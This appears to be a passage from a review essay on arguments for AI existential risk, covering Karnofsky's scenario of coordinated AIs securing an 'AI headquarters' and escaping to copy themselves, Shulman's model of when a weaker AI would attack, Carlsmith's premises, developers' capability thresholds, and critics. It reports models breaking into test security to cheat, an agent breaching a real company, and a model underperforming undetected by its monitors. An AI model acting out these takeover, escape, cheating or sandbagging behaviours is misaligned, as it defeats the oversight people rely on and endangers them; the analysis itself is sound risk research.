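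The second hurdle is mainly a problem for arguments with a weaker capability premise. A superintelligence would be equally capable whether it took thirty days or thirty years to arrive, so authors who keep the strong premise but drop the explosion have to clear only the first and third hurdles. The first is the harder of the two. While capabilities rose gradually, the world would contain many AI systems somewhat less capable than the most advanced one, and people could use these to study the leading system, guard against it and strengthen their own defences. MIRI's confidence in extinction requires all of these efforts to fail, and without an explosion, they would have to fail for some reason other than its speed.

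## Arguments that assume expert-level skill in very large numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources than they do, and could then defeat humanity if they worked together. He expects Bostrom's reasoning about superintelligence to convince many readers, but he doesn't think the danger depends on superintelligence.

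In "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", Holden Karnofsky compares a large number of AIs to a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as we are, who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would have reason to worry even if none of them were cleverer than our best scientists.

### What Karnofsky assumes

Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person could do remotely from a computer. He supposes that it arrives around 2036 and that each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, software engineer or financial trader. By "defeat" he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

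He sets aside why AIs would want to do this and stipulates that humans, "for some weird reason", keep designing AI systems that coordinate with each other to try to overthrow humanity. He then has to argue only that such systems would find an opportunity and that people would fail to stop them.

In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies deploy huge numbers of AI copies because it is profitable. The AIs mostly behave themselves while their numbers and responsibilities grow, in a collective version of Bostrom's treacherous turn. Because humans can switch off the servers they run on, the AIs would try to secure what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they can safely run servers, do research and build equipment. They might use money, persuasion or blackmail to get people to rent it for them. They might also exploit security holes to take over a company's servers while appearing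 to still do the company's work. From there they could earn money, infiltrate computer systems around the world and develop weapons until they could overpower everyone else.

Keeping the number of AIs small wouldn't necessarily prevent this. A single human-level AI that escaped could hack or rent servers, copy itself and use the copies' earnings to pay for more copies. Karnofsky describes this situation with the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

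Karnofsky calls these details speculative and doesn't rely on any one of them, but his argument does rely on the AIs coordinating. One objection is that if many companies and governments have AI, they will keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. That is true only if nearly all the AIs take the same side. If 300 million copies exist and a tenth of them join a plot, the other 270 million are equally skilled and can help people find and stop the 30 million plotters.

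Karnofsky says little about how the AIs would coordinate, except that they could, for instance, email each other. They would also have to find out which other AIs shared their aims without alerting the ones that didn't, which would be harder than sending messages. Copies of one model might share goals, but models from rival companies would need a reason to join in.

### How many copies a developer could run

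Karnofsky's population figure comes from a simple comparison. Training an AI model takes far more computation than running it, and a developer still has the training hardware once training is over. The developer can use that hardware to run copies:

Copies that can run for a year = computation used in training / computation one copy uses in a year

Karnofsky assumes that training a human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so one copy uses about 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. The computation used for training could therefore run about 317 million copies for a year, which he rounds to 300 million.

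That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. These comparisons are conservative in one respect, because the copies run day and night. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion employees.

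The formula gives a total amount of work rather than the number of copies running at any moment. If training took a year, the same hardware could run 300 million copies continuously. Training in three months would require hardware four times as powerful, which could run 1.2 billion copies.

Both inputs are very uncertain. Karnofsky adapts them from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but his figure for the computation needed to run a copy is a tenth of her central estimate. Using her figure for that input alone would cut the population from 300 million to about 30 million. He notes that using her central estimates for both inputs would raise it, because she also expects training to need more computation than he assumes. The population could also grow from his starting point of 300 million if the copies earned money to rent more hardware or found ways to run more copies on the hardware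 they have.

### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt made a similar calculation in 2023, but he started from existing language models. These models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing a token during training takes about three times as much computation as producing one afterwards, whatever the size of the model. So the amount of computation used to train a model on a trillion tokens would be enough for the trained model to produce about three trillion.

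The computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could have produced about 900 billion tokens. Steinhardt estimates that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens. At that rate, 900 billion tokens amount to about 3,400 years of thinking.

He then projected this figure forward to a hypothetical model he called GPT2030:

1. He expected its training to use about 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 33,000 times as much as GPT-3's.
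2. The best use of extra training computation is to split it between a larger model and more data, so the amount of data grows with the square root of the total. The square root of 33,000 is about 180, which raises 3,400 years to about 620,000.
3. GPT-3 was about four times too large for its training budget. Correcting for this gives about 2.5 million years.
4. Developers might run short of good training data, so he lowered the estimate to 1.8 million years.

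His range of 400,000 to 10 million years covers the middle half of the outcomes he considered plausible. He thought even this was probably too narrow.

Steinhardt also expected GPT2030 to work about five times as fast as a person, with a range from half human speed to twenty times human speed. At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies could each do a year's work in 2.4 months. But making each copy faster doesn't increase the total work that a given set of chips can do. If GPT2030's training took 1.2 years, the same chips would need 1.2 years to do 1.8 million years of work, so doing it in 2.4 months would require six times as much computing power. Steinhardt thought a developer with a strong enough reason could perhaps run ten times as many copies by acquiring more hardware.

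A developer can also give up some throughput for speed. In Steinhardt's model, cutting total throughput to one-fifth would let each copy run 25 times faster, at 125 times human speed. That could be worthwhile for an urgent task that is hard to divide among copies.

Steinhardt's method gives a much smaller population than Karnofsky's. Even for a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP, it gives only about 18 million copies running for a year, because it implies that each copy needs about 18 times as much computation per second as Karnofsky assumed. But 18 million expert-level workers would still be a very large organisation.

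Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to differ from a sped-up human. He thought it would be better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and that waiting for experiments would slow it down. He also guessed that it could do only a few days' worth of human work before it needed to be reset or corrected. If it worked at five times human speed, somebody would have to check on each copy every several hours. Copies that were checked so often would find it hard to conspire against the people supervising them.

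### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a more formidable population, made up of millions of copies of one model, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. He calls this population a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Like Karnofsky, he gets the number of copies by assuming that the developer reuses its training hardware to run them, and he says the number matches the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027.

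Amodei asks readers to imagine being a national security adviser when such a country, with perhaps 50 million inhabitants, appears in about 2027. It can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. The adviser would have to consider whether the country was hostile, whether terrorists or a dictator could use it, and whether it would disrupt the world even if it were peaceful. Amodei thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

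He doesn't assume that it would choose to. He rejects the claim that training inevitably makes AI seek power, and thinks people who don't build AI systems overestimate how well they can predict what those systems will do. But he thinks AI is hard to control and often behaves strangely. A model might, for example, imitate the rebellious machines in the science fiction it was trained on, or take a moral idea to the extreme of killing people. If some of these behaviours are persistent and destructive, a sufficiently capable system could be dangerous even without a general drive for power.

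Amodei assumes far more than expert-level skill. His AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and the inhabitants of his imaginary country are all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist. That is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. If the country's 50 million people had only ordinary professional skills and worked at ordinary speed, they would be a workforce slightly larger than Germany's, and few national security advisers would expect them to conquer the world. With the same skills but ten times the speed, they would do as much work as 500 million people, which is more worrying and closer to Karnofsky's scenario. Someone who finds Amodei's country frightening may be reacting mainly to its inhabitants' genius, so the thought experiment gives only limited support to the argument from numbers.

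### The cost of running each copy

All these population figures are based on the assumption that a trained AI is cheap to run. Reasoning models have made this less certain. They work through a problem at length before answering, sometimes trying several approaches, so one answer can take a lot of computation. OpenAI's o3 model cost about $3,000 per task in its most expensive setting. If the first human-level AI were as expensive to run, its developer might be able to run only a small population.

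Figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, show how large this effect can be. Its *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) reports that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. Eight such tasks, a full day's work for a person, would use 800,000 to 8 million tokens. At Steinhardt's rate of 500 tokens a minute, a person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5 would use 3 to 33 times as many. If the same were true of GPT2030, Steinhardt's 1.8 million years of work would shrink to between 54,000 and 540,000 years.

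Although the extra computation means a developer can run fewer copies of a model, each copy may accomplish more. A model that tries twenty approaches to a problem and picks the best, for example, is doing something a team of people might do. The objection is therefore strongest when a model needs all that computation just to match one person.

Falling prices, though, make it easier to run expert-level AI in very large numbers. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. A more recent estimate from Epoch AI, listed on its *Economic impact of AI* page in September 2026, is that the price has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Suppose the first AI to match a human expert costs $1,000 for an hour's worth of work.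 After two years, the same work would cost $40 if the price fell fivefold each year, or about $6 if it fell 13-fold.

The best AI isn't necessarily getting cheaper, however. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the progress on benchmarks has come from using more expensive models. Together, the two trends suggest that expert-level AI would be expensive when it first appeared and cheap soon afterwards. High running costs would then delay Karnofsky's huge population of AIs rather than prevent it. The delay matters to his argument because it would give people time to study a small number of human-level AIs before there were hundreds of millions, and would give developers time to build something more capable.

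### What existing hardware could run

Several recent estimates of how many AI workers could run are based on today's chips, so they don't depend on guesses about future training runs. In the most careful one, from October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for running its models, and that these models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day.

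If a token from GPT-5 were worth as much as a token of human thought, 19 trillion tokens a day would equal the work of about 80 million people. The token counts from the software tasks give 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Others have made rougher estimates. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, calculates that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) compares the limits set by chips, electricity and revenue, and finds that chips are the tightest. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written to accompany a scenario about the near future, projects what a leading company could run at the end of 2027.

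| Estimate | Hardware | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Milkweed | World, end of 2024 | 8 million at any moment |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million, each working an eight-hour day |
| 01.me, March 2026 | World | 6.8 million |
| AI 2027 | 6 percent of one company's computing power, end of 2027 | 1 million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Memory chips shipped through 2027 | 33 to 171 million frontier agents at any moment |

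Epoch's estimate gives OpenAI alone about as many workers as the other early estimates give the whole world, partly because Epoch counts eight-hour days, while the chips run for twenty-four hours. Its 7 million workers correspond to about 2.3 million working at any moment, or roughly five per H100. Milkweed's figure is two per H100, which is fairly close given how much guesswork both estimates involve.

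Karnofsky's assumption that each copy of a human-level AI needs 10¹⁴ operations per second gives a similar answer. On Epoch's figures, each of OpenAI's H100-equivalents was doing about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, enough for 2.4 copies. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's stock at about 15 million in January. If all those chips ran human-level AI at the same rate, they could support about 36 million copies.

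His 300 million would therefore take eight or nine times the computing power that existed in the world at the start of 2026. That is a lot for one developer, but he was writing about 2036. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. At that rate, the stock would be large enough after two more years. A single developer would need longer to reach that amount, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

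The type of work matters as well as the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text is in the model's context. An agent that works on one project for days needs a lot of context, so the lower end is probably the better guide to the kind of AI in Karnofsky's scenario.

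Newer chips are better suited to running AI agents. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes an Epoch estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak computing speed grew 2.6-fold. These figures are modelled, and when Epoch tested one of the new chips on a real AI model, the chip delivered about half the predicted output.

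William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think growth like this matters more than the current total. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Their measure includes improvements in what AI can do as well as in how much of it can run, so it isn't a growth rate for the number of copies. But it does show why having only a few million AI workers today is little reassurance about the 2030s.

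### How close AI is to expert-level skill

The estimates of today's AI workforce cover only tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI stresses that OpenAI couldn't use its 7 million digital workers to replace 7 million employees, because current systems fail at some tasks however much computation they use. How close Karnofsky's premise is to coming true therefore depends on how skilled AI systems are as well as how much hardware is available.

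On some tests, AI already does better than experts. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that in early 2023 the best models did little better than random guessing on a set of difficult science questions, but that two years later the best models outscored people who had science doctorates or were studying for them. Amodei says that models are beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and that some of the strongest engineers he has met now have AI do almost all their coding. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since his company sells such models.

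Much expert work lacks the precise questions and checkable answers of benchmark problems, and an Epoch researcher found that AI did worse on real tasks from his own job. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, he describes asking Claude to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model. The page worked but had so many factual errors and missing parts that he couldn't use it. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote an article from data he supplied. The article looked fine at first, but he would rather have rewritten it from scratch than corrected it. Several stronger models have appeared since then, so these failures may be out of date. He gave AI an even chance of managing the web page by late 2027 and the article by around the end of 2028.

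Steinhardt thought some of this unevenness would last until 2030. He expected GPT2030 to beat most professional mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems. In machine-learning research, he expected it to run experiments and write them up, while people chose the direction and judged the results.

Karnofsky's scenario depends on AIs doing work without precise questions or checkable answers. To set up a secret headquarters, they would have to choose between plans, notice when a plan was going wrong, and keep the plan hidden for months. Running more copies would help only if some of them could tell a good plan from one that merely looked good.

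## Arguments that assume only a few dangerous capabilities

Karnofsky's argument assumes AIs that are good at nearly everything a skilled person can do on a computer. But an AI might need to be good at only a few things to do great harm. One that could design and spread a lethal virus would be dangerous even if it couldn't balance a company's accounts. Arguments of this kind assume fewer capabilities, and AI developers now test their models for some of them.

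### Sotala's crucial capabilities

Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, points out that superintelligence matters to the debate because it is assumed to include the abilities needed to take over the world. An AI with only those abilities would be just as worrying, though it might be too limited in other areas to count as a superintelligence. Sotala calls these abilities crucial capabilities. He focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and expects that there are others.

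*Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (Sotala 2024), a Polish translation of the chapter that the post summarises, divides the case for AI risk into a capability claim, that AI could become able to do serious harm, and a value claim, that it could act on values that conflict with humanity's. Authors often state the capability claim as the possibility that an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala thinks this is stronger than the argument needs. Suppose an AI launches an attack that destroys both civilisation and itself. The AI never dominated the world, so it had no decisive strategic advantage, but the outcome is still a catastrophe.

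Sotala therefore proposes a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough of an advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He defines a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being across the world and kill at least ten million people, roughly one person in 800. An AI able to dominate the world could presumably do that much damage, so Sotala's premise is logically weaker than Bostrom's.

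However, Sotala's argument can assume less partly because its conclusion is milder. Ten million deaths would be a terrible disaster but not an existential catastrophe, and whether such capabilities could cause extinction is a separate question. Sotala suggests that a disaster on this scale could strain institutions and make cooperation and long-term planning harder, which might allow the next out-of-control AI to do far more damage. This route to existential catastrophe is plausible, but it adds a step that an argument from world domination doesn't need.

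Sotala also sees a good reason to study the strongest AI, since measures that could cope with an AI capable of world domination would most likely cope with a weaker one. But he thinks that if world domination turned out to be extremely unlikely, people might dismiss most AI safety research as irrelevant. He also thinks a defence that prevents domination may not prevent lesser catastrophes. For example, if the world had many rival AIs of similar strength, perhaps none could dominate it, but one could still release a pathogen.

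How capable an AI must be to be dangerous depends on the world's defences and on what people have given it access to. The same skill at designing pathogens is a greater threat to a world that takes two years to produce a vaccine than to one that takes two weeks. Sotala notes that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a nuclear power's arsenal. An AI with that authority wouldn't need any special skill at warfare either.

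### When a weaker AI would attack

A superintelligence could wait until it was almost certain to win. A less capable AI might never reach that point, so it is natural to ask why it would attack at all. Sotala answers with a simple model from Carl Shulman. If *P* is the AI's probability of success and *U* is how much it values each outcome, attacking is rational when:

*P* × *U*(success) + (1 − *P*) × *U*(failure) > *U*(cooperation)

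Rearranging this gives the lowest probability of success at which the AI would attack:

*P* > (*U*(cooperation) − *U*(failure)) / (*U*(success) − *U*(failure))

Suppose the AI values a successful attack at 100 and a failed one at 0. If it values continued cooperation with humans at 60, it will attack only if its chance of winning is above 60 percent. But if it expects its developers to replace it soon, or a rival AI to take over first, cooperation might be worth only 5, and it will attack if its chance of winning is above 5 percent. Sotala describes a scenario in which many mediocre AIs reason this way. Most of them know they will probably lose, and people eventually contain them all, but some do catastrophic damage first.

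This weakens the assumption that a misaligned AI will wait to attack until it can win. People would learn about the problem from early attacks, but those attacks could kill millions.

The model also suggests that some crucial capabilities would be less useful to an AI than to a human attacker. A pandemic is hard to aim, so an AI that still depended on people to run power stations and make chips would endanger its own survival by starting one. Sotala expects an AI to be more willing to attack if it can choose its targets precisely, or if machines already do most of the work that keeps it running. A terrorist who wanted to kill as many people as possible would have no such reason to hold back. An AI's skill in biology could therefore become dangerous through misuse well before the AI had any reason to use it for its own ends.

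### Carlsmith's APS systems

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also starts from a limited set of abilities, but he is concerned only with AI that seeks power for itself. His argument is about APS systems, which have three properties:

- **Advanced capabilities.** They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy, hacking or persuasion.
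- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models are good enough to represent what would happen if the system gained or kept power over people and its surroundings.

A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. The Go program AlphaGo makes plans, but it models only the board, so it has no strategic awareness. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it chose the plan to advance an objective of its own.

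Carlsmith includes planning and awareness because he thinks AI that doesn't seek power is much easier to contain. Such AI may do a great deal of harm, but it won't resist when people try to stop it. His argument therefore also leaves out cases in which people use AI to gain power for themselves.

Carlsmith considers several more familiar conditions and concludes that the danger doesn't require any of them. Superintelligence requires far more breadth than an APS system needs. "Human-level AI" can mean a system that is generally as intelligent as a human, a system that can do anything a particular human can do, or a level of automation at which machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Carlsmith prefers the last definition, but he doesn't think AI has to reach that level to be dangerous. People use "AGI" for human-level AI, for a human-like ability to learn, and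 sometimes without any clear meaning. He also avoids defining the systems by how much they transform the world, because that is the result he is trying to predict.

Neither premise implies the other, because Carlsmith's requires less breadth than Karnofsky's but more skill. An APS system that was better at hacking than any human but hopeless at law, accounting and biology would satisfy only Carlsmith's premise. A workforce of AIs that matched skilled professionals in every field, without beating the best humans in any of them, would satisfy only Karnofsky's.

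The difference is less clear for groups of AIs, because Carlsmith allows a system to consist of many smaller systems that interact. A million competent AI engineers working well together might outperform the best human engineer, so Karnofsky's population could count as one very large APS system if its members coordinated.

### Multiplying Carlsmith's six credences

Carlsmith gives a credence, or subjective probability, for each of his six premises. He estimates each credence assuming that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the credences gives his probability that all six premises are true by 2070.

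| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
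| 5. Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He doubts premise 2 mainly because collections of specialised systems, without planning or strategic awareness, could do most of the work people want from AI. On premise 5, he stresses that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from humans losing control over the future. An AI that outperforms the best individual humans may still lose to human organisations, especially those with well-behaved AI systems of their own.

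Suppose the first premise required a more demanding kind of system, such as APS systems that surpass the best humans in every field, and this halved the credence in it to 32.5 percent. The combined probability of premises 2 to 6, about 7.9 percent in Carlsmith's version, would then have to double to 15.8 percent to keep the result at 5.1 percent. Raising premise 3 from 40 to 80 percent would be enough, as would raising premises 3 and 5 from 40 to about 57 percent each.

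Some increase in the combined probability of the later premises is reasonable, because a more capable system would be harder to stop. But doubling that probability would imply that there is no risk in futures where only weaker APS systems arrive. Carlsmith's 5.1 percent already includes the risk from stronger systems, since they are also APS systems, and doubling would attribute all of it to them. If the combined probability rose by half instead, the stronger systems would account for three-quarters of the risk and the weaker ones for the rest.

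Carlsmith warns that his definition includes some systems that might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. He chose to include too many systems rather than too few, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. Estimates of the later premises therefore have to cover these less threatening systems too. If someone accepts 65 percent for APS systems of any kind but then pictures only the most formidable ones, they might put the later premises at 15.8 percent instead of 7.9. Their result would be about 10 percent, twice Carlsmith's figure, because they combined the probability of a weak premise with the consequences of a strong one.

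Carlsmith didn't put much weight on the exact result. His estimates ranged from about 1 to 40 percent with less and more pessimistic inputs, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He notes that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more premises can lower the result. To check for this, he wrote a version with three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 percent. Multiplying these gives 4.6 percent, close to the original figure, though he admits that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises.

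The calculation also leaves out all other ways of reaching the same outcome, which Sotala's approach is meant to capture. If each of three crucial capabilities had an independent 10 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. The chances are unlikely to be independent, since the same advances in AI could produce all three capabilities and the same failures of oversight could leave them unchecked. If either all three led to catastrophe or none did, the probability would still be only 10 percent, because adding possible catastrophes to the list raises the total only if they can happen separately.

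### Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities they test for and what protections each level of capability requires. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also reports that OpenAI includes an area only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

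Like Sotala's list, this one includes biological and cyber capabilities, but OpenAI deals with persuasion outside the framework, through rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also has a separate group of abilities that don't yet meet its criteria, including long-range autonomy and an AI's ability to copy itself and adapt. A capability left off the main list therefore isn't necessarily harmless, because it may, for instance, be too hard to measure. Self-improvement wouldn't harm anyone directly, but an intelligence explosion would depend on it.

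OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability is called Critical. A model can reach it in either of two ways, both of which concern hardened targets, meaning systems with strong defences:

- It can find flaws that are unknown to a system's makers and develop working attacks on them, called zero-day exploits. It must be able to do this without human intervention, at all levels of severity, in many hardened systems that are critical in the real world.
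- It can devise and carry out a new strategy for a cyberattack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level, one below Critical. In August 2026, it said that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model at that level.

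Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol on this test and found two previously unknown flaws, which it used in an attack. In assessments led by experts, it found its own way through the defences of a hardened browser, so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user account full control.

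These impressive results fit the first condition better than the second. But that condition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples concern only a few kinds of software. OpenAI therefore had to judge how well Astra would do against systems it hadn't attacked.

Anthropic defines two levels of AI capability related to chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of its policy, describes a model at the lower level, CB-1, as one that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model and says it gave that model the same protections against chemical and biological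 misuse.

The upper boundary has been harder to apply. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The exact wording of a level can settle a case like this. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic's description of CB-2 used to focus on helping moderately resourced teams backed by experts. The newer version requires a model that can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. This is a much stricter requirement, though Anthropic described the change as a clarification. A model that made an expert team work twice as fast would not meet CB-2 if the team still needed its best specialist.

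### What a crossed threshold establishes

When a model crosses a capability threshold, that supports the first step of a risk argument, which is that AI has a certain ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". That description leaves open whether anyone will give Astra those tools for a harmful purpose, whether the model would use them harmfully on its own, and whether defenders would stop an attack.

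OpenAI plans separately for misuse by people and for unauthorised actions by the model. To study the second danger, it took the hardest tasks from a hacking test and gave models a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra, the more capable hacker, never did. This is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own simulation of one kind of opportunity to cheat. The company also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it revealed in its written reasoning, which makes misbehaviour harder to detect.

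Estimates of risk can also change for reasons other than capability. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It cited greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

Astra's Critical rating also doesn't show that Carlsmith's first premise has come true. Hacking is on his list of tasks that bring power, but an APS system has to outperform the best humans at such tasks. OpenAI's condition instead requires a model to work without human intervention. An APS system must also make plans to achieve objectives and understand how power would help it. A model could find and exploit security flaws extremely well without doing either.

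A model below a threshold isn't necessarily safe. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the breach to an unreleased model other than Astra. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so a model without that rating had already attacked a real company. Tests can also underestimate a model that performs badly on purpose. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing.

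Both companies have been revising their approach. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. According to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations, the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on assessing the overall risk. Sotala's point about defences is a good argument for such a change, because the danger from a given capability changes as defences change. For example, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in V8, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers. Once they fix the flaws, Astra will be as skilled as before but will have two fewer ways to attack.

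## Critics who doubt that intelligence brings power

Fixing a browser's security flaws makes an AI hacker less dangerous without making it any less skilled. Some critics extend this point to intelligence in general. They think an AI's power depends mostly on its tools, resources and legal rights, and on how people respond to it. If they are right, showing that extremely capable AI will exist is still far from showing that it could take control from humans.

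### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that to understand how AI will affect the world, we should study power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. They still take AI seriously, comparing it to electricity.

Later that year they restated their thesis in a guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argued that a long chain of causes connects an increase in AI capability to any effect on society. Developers have to turn new methods into products, people have to learn to use the products, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step gives people a chance to influence the result. Many of the limits on AI's power also lie outside AI systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

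Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) separates intelligence from power when considering systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Introductions to AI risk often say that humans dominate other species because we are more intelligent, and that something more intelligent than us would dominate us. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what earlier people discovered and from the banks, markets and communications that let him cooperate with millions of others. Barack and Jaegle (2022) make a similar philosophical point in *Extended Intelligence*, arguing that the disposition to perform tasks successfully belongs to an agent together with its context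 and generally won't survive a change of context.

Grace concludes that an AI twice as clever as any human could buy a larger share of the technology that everyone else can buy, but wouldn't have technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Someone who expects a slightly superhuman AI to invent better weapons by itself is comparing it with a single person when they should be comparing it with a hundred thousand.

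She allows for exceptions. If no mathematician can solve a certain problem, humanity can't solve it either, so an AI slightly better than the best mathematician may be ahead of the whole species. Hacking may sometimes work this way, since finding a single flaw that everyone else has missed can be enough for an attack.

Grace also doubts that intelligence reliably beats other advantages. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage that falls far short of world domination. This evidence is limited because it compares humans with one another, in a society whose laws prevent the cleverest from taking what they want. Grace answers part of this objection by arguing that human abilities vary a great deal. In chess, for example, the gap between the worst and best players is large compared with the gap between amateur and random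 play. But this doesn't show what would happen if one side were far outside the human range.

Her argument doesn't show that AI would be weak, either. She thinks AIs would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's accumulated knowledge and at coordinating. But an author still has to explain how the AI would get the other things that power depends on.

### The comparison with corporations

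Corporations can do things far beyond any individual's abilities. They pursue goals that don't fully match human values, and they seek power. Grace rewrites the basic argument for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI" and finds that most of it still seems to work. Yet people don't generally regard corporations as an existential threat. If the argument fails for corporations, it must be missing a premise that distinguishes AI from them.

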